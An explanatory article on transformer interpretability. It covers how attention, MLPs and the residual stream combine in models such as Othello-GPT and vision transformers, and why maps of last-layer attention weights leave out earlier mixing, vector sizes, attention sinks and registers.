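# Reading Only the Last Layer's Attention in a Transformer, and What Earlier Attention Layers and MLPs Contribute

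## How a transformer turns its input into a prediction

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as pieces of words, patches of an image or moves in a board game, and gives every possible output a score. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The network is a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from different places in the sequence. For any two places, a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight, sets how large a share of the mix at one place comes from the other. A table or heat map of these weights is called an attention map.

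Attention maps are easy to draw and look like explanations. If a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a map showing heavy weight on "Colosseum" seems to explain why. Many such maps show only the last layer, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks in detail, usually examine every layer. Whether the last layer is enough depends on what the other layers do, so it helps to follow one input through the whole model.

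### One layer, two additions

The input is a sequence of items, one at each position. In a language model each item is a word piece, and in Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, each item is a move. The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in Othello-GPT) for the item at each position, and each layer then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Earlier layers affect later ones through the stream, which does no computing of its own.

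Each layer makes two additions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write them out for Othello-GPT. In slightly different notation they are:

$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(x_{\le i}^{l})$$

$$x_i^{l+1} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, counting layers from 0. The first line is the attention layer, which sums the outputs of several heads $h$ that run in parallel. The second line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose input is the residual stream after the attention layer has updated it.

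The subscripts matter more than anything else in these two lines. The attention term depends on $x_{\le i}$, the streams at position $i$ and at all earlier positions. The MLP term depends on position $i$ alone. So attention moves information between positions, and an MLP can only work on what has already arrived. If the MLP at position 10 makes use of something that entered the network at position 3, some attention head must have carried it over, in that layer or an earlier one. (The restriction to earlier positions is the causal mask. It stops a network that predicts the next item from seeing that item in advance.)

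An MLP is made up of neurons. Each neuron measures how well the stream matches a learned pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a copy of Othello-GPT with 2,048 neurons per layer. L1N421 means neuron 421 in layer 1, and L5H5 means head 5 in layer 5.

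The equations leave out layer normalisation, in which the network rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention layer and each MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that one can merge this step into the neighbouring weights if one treats the scaling factor as a constant.

### The two parts of an attention head

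A head first has to settle where its information comes from. It multiplies the stream at each position by two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to produce a query and a key. The better the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, the higher the score for that pair. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

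where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in Othello-GPT. With three positions to choose from and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights, and they are all that an attention map shows.

What the head moves is a separate matter, and two other matrices govern it:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

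The value matrix $W_V$ extracts part of the content at position $j$, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts that part into a vector the head can add to the stream at position $i$. In Othello-GPT, these steps reduce 512 numbers to 64 and expand them back to 512, so one head carries only a small part of the content at its source position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source position is completely separable from what the head reads there and how it writes the result to the stream. Two heads could therefore have identical attention maps but add quite different vectors to the stream.

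### From the last vector to a score

After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix. This gives every possible output a raw score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The network does this at every position, but only the final position's scores determine the prediction for the next word or move.

Since the stream is a sum and this last multiplication is linear, each logit is also a sum. With the scaling factor held fixed, the logit for a given move in Othello-GPT splits into seventeen terms: one from the starting vector, eight from the attention layers and eight from the MLPs. Each term is that component's direct effect on the logit. A component's total effect also includes its influence through later components, and can be very different from its direct effect.

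*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". At first, the residual stream at the position of "Peace" holds nothing about "Nobel". Head L0H0 attends to the previous word and copies "Nobel" across. Neuron L1N42 then responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". No other component, including the attention in layer 1, contributes to the prediction. The head has no direct effect on "Prize" because it acts only through the neuron, but the network would not predict "Prize" without it. If layer 1 were the network's last layer, a map of that layer's attention would miss the step that copied "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".

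Real networks are far messier, of course, and nobody hands the researcher a list of the components that count. That takes measurement.

### Four measuring tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some property of the input from the residual stream. To recover the state of one Othello square, Nanda and colleagues multiply the stream's 512 numbers by a 512-by-3 matrix, which gives one score for each of the square's three possible states. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form a later layer could easily extract, but not that any later layer does so. Ferrando and colleagues state plainly that this evidence is correlational.

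The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own unembedding to the residual stream at each layer, as if the network stopped there, to get a provisional prediction. The version in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) applies the final layer normalisation first. This method too shows only what can be read from the stream at that layer. The leading candidate at layer 10 may drop out by the end, and information that later layers rely on need not look like a prediction.

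Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the logits change. Using the average is a little easier to defend, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. The result can be misleading if the altered residual stream is unlike any that occurred in training, because the logits may then change for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role. It can also understate the component's importance if other components partly compensate for its removal.

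Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output the same component produced on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the network on the first prompt and saves its internal vectors. The researcher then runs it on the second prompt, overwrites one vector with the saved version, and checks how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so any change must come from the landmark, a difference too specific for ablation to isolate.

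The results depend on the direction of the swap. In the "Nobel Peace" example, suppose the other input is two random words. Putting vectors from the random run into the "Nobel Peace" run shows that the head, the neuron and both starting vectors are necessary for predicting "Prize". The reverse swap shows that only the neuron is sufficient to restore "Prize", because its output in the "Nobel Peace" run already includes the effect of the head. Restoring the head alone doesn't help while the vector for "Peace" is still wrong. A researcher who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that attention played no part in the prediction.

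Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use *PatchLens*, a browser tool for non-experts, to show that a vector's logit lens reading can differ from its effect when copied into another run. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens applied to the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that vector into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" still changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

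### The rules of Othello

A correct intermediate result is hard to define for language but easier for a board game, because a short program can compute the true state of the board after every move.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, starting with Black. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, each move must enclose at least one opposing disc. This means that an unbroken line of opposing discs must run between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, along a row, column or diagonal. All enclosed discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no such move forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

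The federation's sample game opens with Black on C4 and White on C3. This is the middle of the board, with B for Black, W for White and a dot for an empty square:

```
     start         after C4       after C3
     C D E          C D E          C D E
  3  . . .       3  . . .       3  W . .
  4  . W B       4  B B B       4  B W B
  5  . B W       5  . B W       5  . B W
```

Black plays C4, which encloses the white disc on D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it black. White then plays C3, which encloses D4 on the diagonal between C3 and E5 and turns it white again. Neither player placed a disc on D4, so its colour follows entirely from moves elsewhere, but it affects which moves are legal next. Black can now play D3 because D4 is white and D5 is black. Black's other legal moves are C2, E6 and F5.

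Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves by the rule they break: the square is already occupied, the move encloses no discs for either player, or it would enclose discs only for the other player. Legality depends on whose turn it is as well as on the discs, so work on Othello-GPT labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the view of the player about to move. A linear probe can read the board from the network's residual stream in the same terms. In the three diagrams, D4 changes colour twice but is always "yours" because the turn changes along with it. D5 stays black, but its label changes with the turn from "mine" to "yours" and back.

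### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built Othello-GPT to find out what a network can learn about a game from lists of moves alone. It has 8 layers with 8 heads each, a residual stream 512 numbers wide, and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 move tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and the input doesn't explicitly include the facts that there is a board, that C3 lies next to C4, or that discs have colours. It doesn't directly identify whose turn it is either, because forfeited turns aren't marked in the list and the same colour then moves twice in a row.

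The team trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic ones. Most later research uses the synthetic version, which was trained to predict the next move in games where each move was picked at random from the legal ones. Since every legal move was equally likely, knowing strategy doesn't improve the predictions, and the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability. After C4 and C3, for example, it gives C2, D3, E6 and F5 a probability of one quarter each.

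On games it had not seen, the network's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Some of the same boards can arise through other move orders, but the move sequences were new to the network, so it can't have memorised them.

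Checking only the network's top choice is a lenient test, though. Cao and colleagues had the network play out 1,000 whole games by drawing moves at random according to its own probabilities, and 885 of the games contained only legal moves. With 58 generated moves per game, that is roughly one illegal move in 500, which is still good for a network that has never been shown a board.

### Networks that start with the board

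Some chess networks have a much easier start because their input is the current board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the 15-layer transformer inside Leela Chess Zero, whose input has one position for each of the 64 squares. The squares have no order in time, so there is no causal mask and every square can attend to every other. The logit for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Maia-3, trained to predict the moves of human players in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), also gives each square its own position. The Maia-3 network in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) has 8 layers with 16 heads each.

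The difference comes from the input format, not from chess itself. Litman notes that another network, Chess-GPT, learned from the text of game records and so belongs with Othello-GPT.

The input format changes what an attention weight refers to. In Leela, a weight links two squares, so it can be drawn directly on the board, which Monroe and colleagues count as a major advantage of their design. In Othello-GPT, a weight links two moves. The square D4 has no position of its own in the input because nobody ever plays on it, so whatever the network computes about D4 has to be stored in the streams of other moves. Leela also starts with the arrangement of the pieces, while Othello-GPT has to work out everything it uses about the discs from the moves. A labelled board makes an attention map easier to read, but a map from Leela's last layer still covers only one of its fifteen layers.

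When Othello-GPT is twenty moves into a game, the eight heads of its last layer assign 160 attention weights at the newest position. A last-layer heat map for the next move would show these weights. By then the network has computed 13,440 attention weights across all layers and positions. It has also run eight MLPs at every position, and attention maps don't display their outputs. The last layer's map shows only one step of this computation, which leaves open what it explains about the prediction.

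## Why the last layer's attention is the one usually shown

Last-layer attention maps are most common in work on classifiers, networks that sort whole images or texts into categories. Many classifiers add an extra position to the input, the class token, that doesn't correspond to any word or image patch. The class token gathers information from the other positions layer by layer, and the output layer computes the category scores from its final vector. The last attention layer is a natural place to look for the source of that vector's information because it is the last point where the class token takes in information from other positions.

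### Who shows these maps

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) calls reading only the last layer's attention "raw attention" and uses it as a baseline for its own method. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) shortens the name to RawAtt and describes it as the simplest attention-based approach. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a review of studies published between January 2020 and January 2024, lists attention from the final layer alone among the most common attention-based explanations.

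Applied papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the last layer's attention. *Adaptive Vision–Language Transformer for Multimodal CNS Tumor Diagnosis* takes maps from the last attention layer to locate tumour regions, then weights them by how strongly each patch affects the score. *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition* averages the heads of the final attention block and shows the resulting heat maps next to photographs of diseased plants. The second paper warns against treating the heat maps as outlines of the lesions.

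Researchers who reverse-engineer circuits do not rely on attention maps alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes the maps as after-the-fact explanations, useful for generating hypotheses that must then be tested, for example by ablation. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) divides the logit for one predicted word, "worst", among all the attention heads and MLP units in the network. An MLP unit in layer 11 that promotes superlatives and another in layer 8 that promotes negations together explain the word fairly well. No attention head contributes more than 0.77 to the logit, compared with 2.14 from the MLP units, so a map of the last layer's attention would explain this prediction poorly.

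The best-known last-layer maps come from DINO, a method for training vision transformers without labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) mapped the class token's attention in the last layer and found that different heads attended to different objects or parts of objects, some of them small or partly hidden. To measure how well a head's attention matched an object, they kept the highest-weighted patches that together held 60% of that attention and compared their shape with the object's true outline. On a scale where 100 is perfect overlap, DINO's best head scored 45.9, compared with 27.3 for the best head of a network of the same size trained with labels and 22.0 for a random baseline.

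This was a striking result about what a network can learn without labels, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the map as an explanation. The network trained with labels classified images slightly better than the one trained without them (79.8% against 77.0%), but its maps matched the objects hardly better than chance. It may recognise objects largely by their surroundings, though it seems at least as likely that the last layer's map misses much of what the network uses.

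### How to make one

A standard vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. The 196 patches and the class token make 197 positions. One image produces about 5.6 million attention weights, which the recipe reduces to 196 numbers.

The researcher first picks the position whose vector determines the prediction. This is the class token in these classifiers and the newest position in a network that predicts the next item, such as Othello-GPT. If the researcher picks another position, the map shows the attention from that position instead.

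Next, the researcher takes that position's row of weights in the last layer, averages it over the heads, and discards the weight that the class token gives to itself. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, then rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. If $a^h_{ci}$ is the weight that the class token $c$ gives patch $i$ in head $h$ of the last layer, the patch's score is

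$$r_i = \frac{\sum_h a^h_{ci}}{\sum_{k \neq c} \sum_h a^h_{ck}}$$

Rescaling the patch weights to add up to 1 hides how much of the class token's attention goes to the patches. If the class token gives itself a weight of 0.9 on one image and 0.1 on another, the patches share 0.1 of the attention in the first case and 0.9 in the second, but the two maps look equally vivid.

Averaging over heads also has a drawback, because it gives a head that adds a large vector to the residual stream no more weight than one that adds almost nothing. Mihaila keeps the 12 heads of the last layer separate for fear of discarding useful information. Caron and colleagues also show heads separately, but their figure of 45.9 is for the best head, which can be identified only by comparing the heads with the true outlines. Someone without those outlines would have to choose by eye, and would probably choose the head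 that best fits what they expected to see. Kibria and colleagues found that some papers don't report how they combined the heads, including one that visualises last-layer attention in a network for detecting depression from health records.

In the last step, Chefer and colleagues make the heat map by arranging the 196 numbers in a grid and enlarging it to the size of the image by interpolation. Each number covers a 16-by-16-pixel square, so the smooth contours in the heat map come from the interpolation, not from the network.

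The recipe does not depend on the category, so if a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the same map is used to explain both "cat" and "dog".

### The case for the last layer

The best argument for showing the last layer's attention is that no information passes between positions after that layer. The final MLP and the output layer work on the class token's vector alone, so anything they use from the patches must already be in that vector.

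The last layer is also the only one where a single row of weights is enough. Its other 196 rows update the patch vectors, which no later step uses in most vision classifiers, as *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) points out. For this reason, *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules* uses the second-to-last layer for its heat maps. It makes them by another method, which relies on how strongly each patch vector affects the score, and the last layer's patch vectors don't affect it at all. In earlier layers every row can matter, because a patch can pass on in layer 6 what it received in layer 5.

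All of this is correct, but in a 12-layer network the class token has already collected information eleven times before the last layer runs, and the residual stream carries that information forward unless a later layer cancels it. The last layer's attention weights would still add up to 1 and produce a picture even if that layer added almost nothing. In the small "Nobel Peace" example, the crucial copying likewise happened one layer before the end.

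Some people who use last-layer attention maps know that these maps have limits. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) calls last-layer attention the most straightforward attribution method but adds that it ignores how information travels through earlier layers. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) rejects it for that reason and instead uses attention rollout, which multiplies together the attention matrices of all the layers. To find out how much information the last layer's attention carries, a researcher has to intervene on it, for instance by replacing the attention in layer 7 of Othello-GPT.

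A second argument is that the last layer is nearest to the output. Only one MLP comes between its attention and the scores, so later steps have less opportunity to transform or undo what the attention adds. Chefer and colleagues provide some evidence for preferring late layers to early ones. When they restricted their own method to a single layer, its maps correctly classified 78.3% of pixels as object or background using the layer closest to the output, and 60.3% using one close to the input. However, their method weights attention by other signals, so the result doesn't directly justify using the plain weights.

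Layers before the last can also pick out objects, sometimes more clearly than the last layer does. In DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, Im and colleagues found that the class token's attention is noisy in the early layers, concentrates on the main object in the middle ones, and drifts towards parts of the background in the final ones. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) grouped DINO's heads by whether they separate objects from background, using the similarity between patches instead of the class token's attention. The final layer had the most heads that separate objects from background, but 4 of its 12 heads were of a different kind, and many of the useful heads were in intermediate layers.

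The strongest evidence for reading a single layer comes from TabPFNv2, a transformer that classifies a row of a table by comparing it with labelled example rows. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the attention weights in one layer as votes for the labels of the example rows. The result has a correlation of 0.89 with the network's own probabilities. Making the weights equal cuts accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common category. So the network's predictions depend heavily on this layer's weights, which can be read almost directly as votes. But this is layer 9, with two more after it, and the researchers had to search through the layers to find it.

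Attention in layer 3 can directly affect the scores, just as attention in layer 11 can, so being close to the output is also less of an advantage than it sounds.

Last-layer attention is also convenient, because one run of the network produces the map without extra training or gradients. This matters to Im and colleagues, whose system uses a network small enough for a phone to select which parts of an image to send to a server. They report that earlier systems of this kind commonly use last-layer attention because it is simple. Another reason to show the attention weights is that the network itself used them to move information. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, argue that explanations taken from a network's internal quantities should tend to be more faithful than those reconstructed from outside, although in their tests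 a method that ignored the network's internals did even better.

This is a good reason to use attention instead of a slower method, but not much of a reason to use only the last layer, since the same run also produces the other layers' weights. Im and colleagues combine the last six layers of DeiT-Tiny with almost no extra computation. Using only the last layer does avoid having to decide how to combine layers, which I suspect explains much of its popularity.

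The remaining argument for showing the last layer is that its vectors carry more abstract information than earlier ones. Early in the network, the vector at a word represents little more than the word itself. By the last layer, it may represent the word's meaning in context, or the fact that the word is part of an insult. Kibria and colleagues say the last layer is usually chosen because final layers encode abstract features that best connect the input to the output. The media bias study also reports that many heads in the final layers of BERT, a widely used text network, focus on words related to the task. On this view, a late attention map is more interesting than an early one because it shows which concepts the network used rather than which raw pixels.

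The map labels those concepts with the original words and patches. But by the last layer, each vector holds processed content, because earlier attention layers have mixed in content from other positions. Im and colleagues suggest this is one reason last-layer maps often highlight background. The vector for a patch of sky next to an owl may by then carry information about the owl, and the heat map will colour the sky. Readers can therefore infer less from a vector's position as its contents become more processed.

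### When the map would be a good guide

These objections suggest that a last-layer attention map can be trusted only if the vector entering that layer at each position describes that position and nothing else. A network with a single attention layer meets this condition automatically, because no earlier attention has moved information between positions. A deeper network could meet it only if its earlier layers moved little information between positions.

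The vectors that the head gathers would also need to be of similar size. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10. The vectors also shouldn't be too alike. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) observes that shifting weight between two identical vectors doesn't change the head's output.

Finally, the prediction would have to depend on one position. Othello-GPT and most vision classifiers meet this condition, but DINOv2, a successor to DINO, does not. According to Schaffer and colleagues, its classifier uses both the class token and the average of all the patches, so the class token's row shows only part of what the last layer contributes. In Leela, the score for a chess move depends on two squares, so a fair map would need both squares' rows.

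Mihaila's method trains a small network to predict which words people would mark as important. Half of the network's inputs are last-layer attention weights from each word to the class token, rather than from the class token to each word. These weights affect only the vector at the word's own position, which the classifier never uses. They can't have influenced the classification, although they may well help to predict what people mark.

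### One-layer board games

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work through by hand. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, and a one-layer transformer receives the list of moves so far. If its only task is to pick a legal move, it needs to avoid occupied squares, and attention alone can do that. Suppose a single head gives every past move the same weight, and each move's vector, at full weight, would lower the logit of its own square by 80. After eight moves, each weight is one eighth, so the logit of every occupied square falls by 10, which makes that square about 22,000 times less likely than the free one.

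The network plays perfectly, and its attention map is completely flat. The map is correct, since all the moves matter equally, but it doesn't help because the information about which square each move rules out is in the vectors. Schaffer and colleagues prove a related result for image classification. A one-layer toy transformer can implement the best possible classifier in infinitely many ways, and in some of them the background patches resemble the object's category more than the object's own patches do.

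Now change the task to spotting a winning move for crosses on square 3. Crosses on 1 and 2 make it a win, and so do crosses on 5 and 7. Crosses on 1 and 7 don't, and neither do crosses on 5 and 2. Put noughts on 4 and 8 each time and keep the attention weights equal. Attention then adds a fixed amount to the logit of square 3 for each cross, say $u_1$ for a cross on square 1. To keep the wins above some threshold $t$ and the other cases below it, the network would need

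$$u_1 + u_2 > t, \quad u_5 + u_7 > t, \quad u_1 + u_7 < t, \quad u_5 + u_2 < t$$

Adding the first two shows that the four amounts sum to more than $2t$, but adding the last two shows that they sum to less, so no choice of amounts works. An MLP solves the problem easily, with one neuron that responds only when 1 and 2 both hold crosses and another that does the same for 5 and 7. Since the MLP runs after the attention, adding it does not change the attention map.

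Legality in Othello involves combinations of this kind because it depends on several discs in a line. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers. The smallest had one layer, with a single attention head and an MLP, and about 95% of its moves were legal on 500 held-out games. The larger networks exceeded 99%, so depth helps, but a model with only one round of attention still does surprisingly well.

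In a one-layer version with eight heads, Hazineh and colleagues found some heads that attend to the moves of the player about to move and others that attend to the opponent's. Because there is only one layer, its attention map covers every transfer between positions, and each position holds only its own move. A reader can see which moves reach the newest position and how the heads sort them by player. But discs may have flipped since those moves were played, so the MLP still has to turn the collected moves into scores for the legal squares. The map doesn't show this step, because it doesn't depend on what the MLP does.

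## What last-layer attention weights leave out

In a transformer with more than one attention layer, the last layer's attention weights don't show every transfer of information between positions. Earlier attention layers also change what each position holds before the last layer attends to it.

### Mixing

In a simplified example, a network has three positions and two attention layers, with no residual connections or MLPs, and its heads copy vectors unchanged. In layer 0, position 2 takes 0.9 of its new content from position 1 and 0.1 from itself, while positions 1 and 3 keep their own content. In the last layer, position 3, which makes the prediction, gives weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to positions 1, 2 and 3.

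| Position | Weight on the last-layer map | Share that its input really supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Position 2 gets 80% of the credit on the last-layer attention map, although its input supplied only 8%, the least of the three. Most of what position 3 collected from position 2 had come from position 1 in the previous layer.

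Residual connections reduce the error. If layer 0 adds its output to each position's old vector instead of replacing it, position 2 enters the last layer with 0.9 parts of input 1 and 1.1 parts of input 2. The last layer's attention output then comes 46% from input 1, 44% from input 2 and 10% from input 3. The attention map no longer ranks the smallest contributor first, but it still shows nearly double input 2's real share.

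In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position in BERT, which has 12 layers. They calculated how strongly each vector responds to a small change in each input word, then turned the responses into shares. A word's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its position after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last, so by the end nearly nine tenths came from other words. The position's own word still contributed far more than an equal share, since the passages averaged 58 tokens, and in the last two layers it remained the largest single contributor about 70% of the time.

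The word labels on a heat map still have some meaning. Brunner and colleagues used a learned linear mapping to match 93% of the last layer's vectors to the right input word. A vector can evidently keep enough of its word to be recognisable even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. So the label on a bright cell correctly names the position, but a reader can't tell from it what information the head collected there.

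They also found that BERT's last layer differs from nearby layers. A mapping trained on the previous layer's vectors recovered noticeably fewer words when applied to the last layer. They suspect that one of BERT's training tasks, which used only the class token, caused the difference. If so, the last layer isn't just a more refined version of the layers below it.

### The size and direction of what a head moves

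Even if every position held only its own input, the attention weights would still leave out the size of the vectors a head moves. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of the attention weight $a_{ij}$ alone, where $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the value and output matrices transform it.

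In BERT the difference is large for some tokens and small for most. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the length of $f(x)$ within a head typically varied by about 22% around its average, but in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token that BERT's input format puts after each passage received very large weights but had very short vectors, so the two largely cancelled out. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this token and close to zero (−0.06) for ordinary words. Common words also contributed less because their vectors were shorter, while their weights were hardly reduced. On an attention map, "the" can therefore look as important as a rare noun that contributes much more.

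Kobayashi and colleagues then tried both measures on a task with a known answer. In a German-to-English translation network, they used attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to. In layer 2, the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. The averages over all layers were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of measure.

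Large attention weights do not reliably indicate which heads matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes ablations from 2019 in which heads that attended strongly to the neighbouring word were among the least important. Heads that focused on rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

Length is not the whole story either, because vectors can cancel. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three positions whose transformed vectors are (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The first two contributions add up to nothing, and the output is (0, 0.2), all of it from the position with the smallest weight and the shortest vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by including direction:

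$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(y_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the head's output. These contribution weights add up to 1, like attention weights, but a position that works against the output gets a negative value. In the example they are 0, 0 and 1. (For a layer with several heads, $y_i$ becomes the sum of all the heads' outputs.)

The pair tested the measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the transformed vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. A good measure should find the tokens whose removal hurts prediction most. Raw attention weights did worst, multiplying them by vector length helped, and including direction brought the largest improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention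 weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contribution weights, or 44.9% when the first token was left out. These percentages are weaker evidence than the removal test because they only compare attention weights with the pair's own measure.

### Attention sinks

The first token makes such a difference because softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, even when no position holds anything useful to the head. Trained networks tend to put the surplus weight on one uninformative position, called an attention sink. In language models this is usually the first token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), it often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. Sinks also occur in the last layer. *Surgery* (2026) describes a head with a strong sink in the final layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, and a head with a weak one in the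 first layer.

Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), they ran into it when they tried to save memory by storing only the most recent tokens. Once the first few tokens dropped out, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens as well was enough to solve the problem.

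So the network depends on the sink, but the particular word there hardly matters. Researchers still disagree about what does. One view is that the sink is a null position for heads that have nothing to collect, which fits the short vectors of BERT's separator. Another is that the network stores information there for later. Cunningham and Muça Cirone have evidence for a third role. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's transformed vectors point slightly away from those of the other tokens, so they cancel some of the noise from many small weights. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank these vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily, whereas it would have changed little if the sink were purely passive.

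Leaving the first token out of a heat map and rescaling the remaining weights makes the map easier to read but hides the attention sink. Similarly, rescaling the patch weights hides the class token's attention to itself.

Another solution is to change the network so that heads don't need a sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax. If three positions each have a score of −5, ordinary softmax still gives each a weight of one third. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces each weight to about 0.007, so the head outputs almost nothing. More recent designs put a gate on the head's output that can shut it off completely. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) deals with diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right and whose sinks move around, often onto blanks and mask tokens. Giving these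 models a dedicated sink token in a fixed place consistently improved their results.

### Registers in vision transformers

Large vision transformers have a counterpart to the attention sink among their image patches. A few patches, about 2% in DINOv2 according to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), develop extremely long vectors and appear as bright spots in attention maps. They tend to lie in parts of the background with little detail.

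In 2023, Darcet and colleagues offered an explanation for the bright spots, which *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) sets out claim by claim. A patch of plain sky repeats what its neighbours contain, so the network can overwrite it and use the position to store information about the whole image. The researchers added registers, extra empty positions that the network can use for storage instead. They reported that registers removed the bright spots and maintained or improved performance, and that the problem appears in networks with more than 300 million parameters. If that is right, this account probably doesn't explain why the attention of a network as small as DeiT-Tiny drifts to the background, and mixing remains the likelier cause there. A 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues traced the bright spots to softmax, as with sinks in language models.

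Vision-language models can have both problems. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that distinguishes between sinks inherited from the image network and sinks that arise inside the language model.

Registers make heat maps cleaner but not necessarily more complete. A register can collect information from the patches, and the class token can then collect it from the register, but a 14-by-14 heat map has no square for the register. Without registers, the bright spot in the sky was at least a visible sign of something unusual.

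### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head works with single numbers instead of vectors, and the values at three positions are 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, but so do equal weights and weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The weights can't be recovered from the output, and everything later in the network would be the same in all three cases.

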